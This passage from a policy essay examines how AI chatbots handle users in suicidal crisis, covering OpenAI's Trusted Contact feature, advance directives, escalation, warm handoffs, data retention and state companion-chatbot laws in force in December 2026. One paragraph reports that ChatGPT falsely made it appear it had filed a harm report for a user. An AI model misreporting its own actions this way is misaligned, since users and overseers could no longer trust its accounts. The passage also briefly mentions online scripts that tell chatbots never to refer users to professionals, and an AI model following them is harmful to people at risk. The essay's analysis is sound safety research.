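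The user can remove her contact at any time, so Trusted Contact is not a self-binding directive. She could presumably do so even after ChatGPT warns her that it may send a notification, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether this would stop a review already under way. She could also switch to another chatbot. Trusted Contact also lacks most of what made Jessica's document persuasive. It has no place for the user to describe her own warning signs, say whether she would want the police involved, or record her state of mind when she signed up.

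OpenAI could let users choose a delay of about two days before a contact's removal takes effect. Standing and Lawlor's argument would support this, since the delay is short and the user can still change her mind. But a woman who leaves a violent partner needs to remove him at once, and he might have pressed her into choosing the delay. Immediate removal is therefore the safer default, even though it lets users easily escape the arrangement in a crisis. It may also persuade people to sign up who would refuse an arrangement they couldn't undo.

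The second step could help people who keep quiet to avoid burdening others, because a contact who accepts the invitation has agreed to be called on. The feature doesn't help people who have nobody they trust. It could also fail when the user's trouble is with the contact, so users should be able to name more than one.

To support the feature, OpenAI cites expert advice that social connection protects people from suicide. Its announcement gives no results showing that the notifications help. Useful data would include how often contacts check in, whether users were later glad they did, and how many users stopped confiding in ChatGPT after the first warning.

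Pendse and colleagues propose a prosocial advance directive, which is closer to Jessica's document. When someone starts using a chatbot for mental health support, the chatbot would invite her to describe the patterns that show she is heading for a crisis and the help she would want. She might ask it to check her beliefs against reality, or to encourage her to talk to a particular friend. It would also ask how she usually socialises and whom she is close to. Daniel could use such a directive to limit his evenings with the chatbot.

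Pendse and colleagues would make this optional and offer it to everyone so that nobody feels singled out, but they haven't tested it. The psychiatric version took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a clinician, and people may not think as carefully in a settings menu. A company that helps a user write instructions about its own product has a stake in what she writes, so independent advice would be valuable, as it is in cases of undue influence.

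### Stating limits and giving reminders

Many users will reach a crisis without having left any instructions, so the chatbot has to find out what they want when they are least able to say. Pendse and colleagues propose a version of role induction in which the chatbot would explain its limits and then ask what the user is looking for. It would store the answer and follow it for the rest of the conversation.

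They also borrow the idea of titration from psychiatry, where doctor and patient adjust a drug and its dose according to how the patient responds. A chatbot would regularly ask which kind of support was helping, and could show how the conversation might have gone under a different style of therapy. This could save people from having to rewrite prompts until something works. It could also train the chatbot to give more of whatever feels best, so developers would have to keep some limits outside the user's control.

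No trial has tested these proposals. Pendse and colleagues suggest testing them with two existing questionnaires, one on people's sense of agency and one on how acceptable they find a form of support. That would show whether the explanations put people off, but not whether they made anyone safer.

The clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside, interviewed by Frances (2025) in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, wants chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine every time they mention suicidal thoughts. But Volpato's participants mostly knew this already, and Manning's ignored such a reminder. A reminder would probably do more good if it included something users didn't know, such as whether any person will see what they have just written.

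Break reminders have a timing problem. New York requires companion apps to remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI, and California requires them to remind minors just as often to take a break. Even the heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial, who averaged under half an hour a day, would probably never have seen one. Someone who had been talking about suicide for three hours might feel rejected if the chatbot suggested a break. Pendse and colleagues call for research on when such notices help and when they discourage people from seeking support.

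### Detection, referral and handoff

Software can recognise many statements about suicide, but neither software nor clinicians can predict well who will act on them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every 100 people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even a detector that identified high-risk people perfectly would flag about 25 to 33 of them for each one who would die in that time. Most of the others would still need help, but the difficulty of prediction is a reason to prefer responses that do little harm when the danger is less than it seemed.

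Their paper is a primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, and accompanied a workshop that OpenAI hosted in March 2026. It reports that the companies' safeguards work less well as a conversation gets longer. Trust also tends to build up in long conversations, so a user may trust a chatbot most when its safeguards are weakest.

Companies respond to signs of suicide risk in different ways. According to the primer's February 2026 comparison, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Claude's software displayed a crisis banner, and ChatGPT offered sympathy, calming exercises and helpline details. The primer identified no company that passed users directly to a human supporter or reported self-harm cases to the police.

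A safety plan, which clinicians write with the patient, lists warning signs, ways of coping, supportive people and emergency contacts, along with steps to keep dangerous things out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a helpline number is not a safety plan. A chatbot could help someone draft most of a plan, ideally before she needs it. But the clinical evidence comes from plans made with trained people, so it may not apply to plans drafted with a chatbot.

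In a "warm handoff", one helper introduces the patient directly to the next instead of giving her a phone number. The primer cites research in which adolescents with depression and anxiety were significantly more likely to take up care after a warm handoff than after an electronic referral. The research took place in a children's clinic with mental health services on the same site, and it didn't measure survival. A chatbot can't introduce a user to a counsellor in person, but it could open a text line to one and, with the user's permission, pass on a summary so that she didn't have to start again. The workshop's participants considered the design of such handoffs largely unsolved.

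Generic referrals have a poor record, as in Ajmani's study. Santos and colleagues tested six leading models in 2025 and found that few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful.

### How firmly to escalate

Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, makes a good case for firmness. She describes the suicidal state as a kind of tunnel vision in which people look for relief from pain, can't remember how they got through earlier crises, and don't realise that the urge will probably weaken within days or even hours. On this view, the chatbot should help the person through the next ten minutes and get them to a human being, pushing harder the more distressed they are. If they ask it to be their therapist, it should decline and help them think of someone to talk to.

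There is evidence that pressing users too hard can backfire. Users describe feeling rejected when a safety mechanism cuts them off, which leads some to look for ways around it. Whiteside mentions scripts circulating online for telling a chatbot never to refer the user to a professional. According to the primer, fear of involuntary hospital treatment also leads many people to hide suicidal thoughts and some to avoid helplines. Minorities at higher risk of police violence have a further reason to stay silent.

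A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let $d$ be the share of people in crisis who tell the chatbot about it, and $h$ the share of those whom its response helps, so that it helps $dh$ of all people in crisis. A firm policy ($f$) then helps more people than a gentle one ($g$) only if

$$\frac{h_f}{h_g} > \frac{d_g}{d_f}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people in crisis disclose under the gentle policy and the response helps 10% of them, or 6% of everyone in crisis. If a firm policy helps 20% of those who disclose, it helps more people overall as long as more than 30% still disclose. If only 25% do, it helps 5% of everyone in crisis, and the gentle policy is better. Interviews show that some people do hold back, but they can't show how many, and they don't measure how much more a firm response helps those who still disclose.

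The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Whiteside's coalition of clinicians and people with experience of suicidal thoughts also wants chatbots to avoid "carceral" responses, meaning those that involve police or confinement. She wants the chatbot to keep offering calming steps while the user is on the line to a counsellor. A chatbot can therefore insist that someone else should know while letting the user choose whom to tell and how. This is also consistent with the survey of people in crisis, in which those with the most markers of risk had almost no overall preference between escalation and further conversation.

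A chatbot could reasonably explain early on what might lead to an alert, ask directly about suicide when there are signs of risk, and stay in the conversation while helping the user contact someone. When a user is in immediate danger, their need can justify more pressure than their trust alone would. Sending police to someone's door on a chatbot's judgement seems much harder to justify, because the chatbot would flag many people and many others might stop talking to it.

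### What companies do with the disclosure

Companies don't need a clinical trial to justify promising not to sell crisis data. People who texted Crisis Text Line could object to its data sharing whether or not it harmed them. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks companies not to make money from young people's emotional states or crisis signals, or use them for targeting or personalisation. Adults in distress seem to deserve the same protection from advertising and sales.

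However, banning all personalisation could make a chatbot less safe. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a past suicide attempt as one of the most reliable signs of future risk. A chatbot with no record of a user's attempt last week will respond to a hopeless remark tonight without taking it into account. Memory can also reinforce delusions and dependence, so developers could reasonably let a chatbot use a past disclosure to protect the user but not to hold their attention.

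### After the crisis

Whiteside's coalition recommends "caring contacts", which are short, supportive messages sent after a crisis. Some good evidence supports them. In a trial that Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published in 2001, people who had refused further care after a hospital stay received brief letters for five years. Their suicide rate was significantly lower in the first two years than that of a similar group who received none. Later trials of such messages have had mixed results. The letters in the 2001 trial came from people, whereas a message from a companion app could easily serve to draw the user back to the app. It should therefore ask whether the user got the help they wanted, without inviting them to resume the chat.

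A calmer user can also say what she thought of the chatbot's response. By interviewing Jessica after her recovery, researchers learned more than they could have from a satisfaction score. She endorsed the treatment and kept the self-binding part of her directive, but she had found the assessment at home frightening and asked that the police come only if necessary. A company could ask Daniel whether he minded staff reading his messages and whether he would want them to tell his brother next time. His answers could become the instructions for a future crisis. If he didn't reply, the company shouldn't count that as approval.

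Pendse and colleagues propose a central place to report harmful chatbot conversations, with staff who investigate and tell the user what went wrong. They describe a man who believed that ChatGPT had drawn him into a delusion about saving the world and who tried to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT made it appear that it had filed a report for him, but it hadn't, and the company's support team sent standard replies.

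Such investigations need records, which complicates deletion. A user may want all records of a crisis conversation erased, and the company should at least stop using them for training or marketing. But automatic deletion would also destroy the evidence if the chatbot had treated her badly, and bereaved families have relied on such logs in court. Letting the user decide after she has recovered would be better than a short fixed deadline. Participants in the March workshop suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations for research, rather than leaving them with any one company.

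A service can also end while people still depend on it. After the disruptions at Replika and OpenAI, a company closing a service should at least offer long notice, a copy of the conversations and help finding other support. Neither California's first companion law nor New York's latest one regulates how a company closes a service. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the penalties in New York could include shutting a chatbot down. An overnight shutdown by court order might hurt some of the children the law is meant to protect.

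### The law in December 2026

In the United States, most of the relevant law comes from the states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services. The table includes some of these laws and three other relevant ones.

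| Law | In force | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it | Penalties up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Crisis detection and referral; AI notice at the start and every three hours | Attorney general; up to $15,000 per day |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Published crisis protocol; for known minors, an AI notice and a break reminder every three hours | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
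| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Time limits for minors; alerts to parents about threats of self-harm | Companies may be liable for failing to act |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Crisis referral, and further intervention if suicidal statements continue | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation |
| New York S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |

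The details of the older New York law come from the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and the Rockland County Business Journal. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the damages and start date for Oregon's law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. This probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, because the exemption for productivity tools applies only to chatbots used for nothing else. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are lobbying for safety rules worded to exempt some key products.

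Oregon's law comes closest to matching the clinical evidence on referrals. According to Tobey and colleagues, it requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how their chatbots respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Showing the same crisis line number again would be hard to defend under that standard.

SB 1119, which California named after Adam Raine, has the strictest rule on escalation. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Unlike a user of Trusted Contact, a teenager under this law doesn't choose who is told about the crisis. The alert could save a child whose parents didn't know she was at risk, but a child who fears her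 parents may not tell the chatbot how she feels, or may lie about her age. A California State Senate press release issued before the bill became law also listed limits on advertising and on selling or sharing children's data.

The newest New York law shows how a protective rule can interfere with good crisis care. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about her mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, and from asking unprompted questions about her emotions that go beyond a direct response to what she wrote. These rules should make it harder for a chatbot to cultivate a child's attachment. Read literally, the first would also make the chatbot ignore a suicide attempt she mentioned the day before, and the law's list of restrictions has no exception for safety. The second might discourage it from asking a girl who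 only hints at suicide whether she is thinking of killing herself. A court might well consider that question a direct response, but a cautious company may avoid the legal risk. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public and allows licensed therapists to use AI only for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records. It exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. The law protects people from software presented as a therapist. Its weakness is that it would probably also bar a supervised system like Therabot outside research, even though Therabot has better evidence behind it than a general-purpose chatbot. People who can't find a therapist may then use ChatGPT,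 which isn't presented as one. It is unclear whether the law covers those conversations, because it defines therapy broadly as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health.

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists, among the problems companies face, rules that contradict each other or lack evidence. California's SB 243 could have supplied some of the missing evidence. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and counting the crisis referrals they displayed, but they don't have to find out whether anyone used those referrals.
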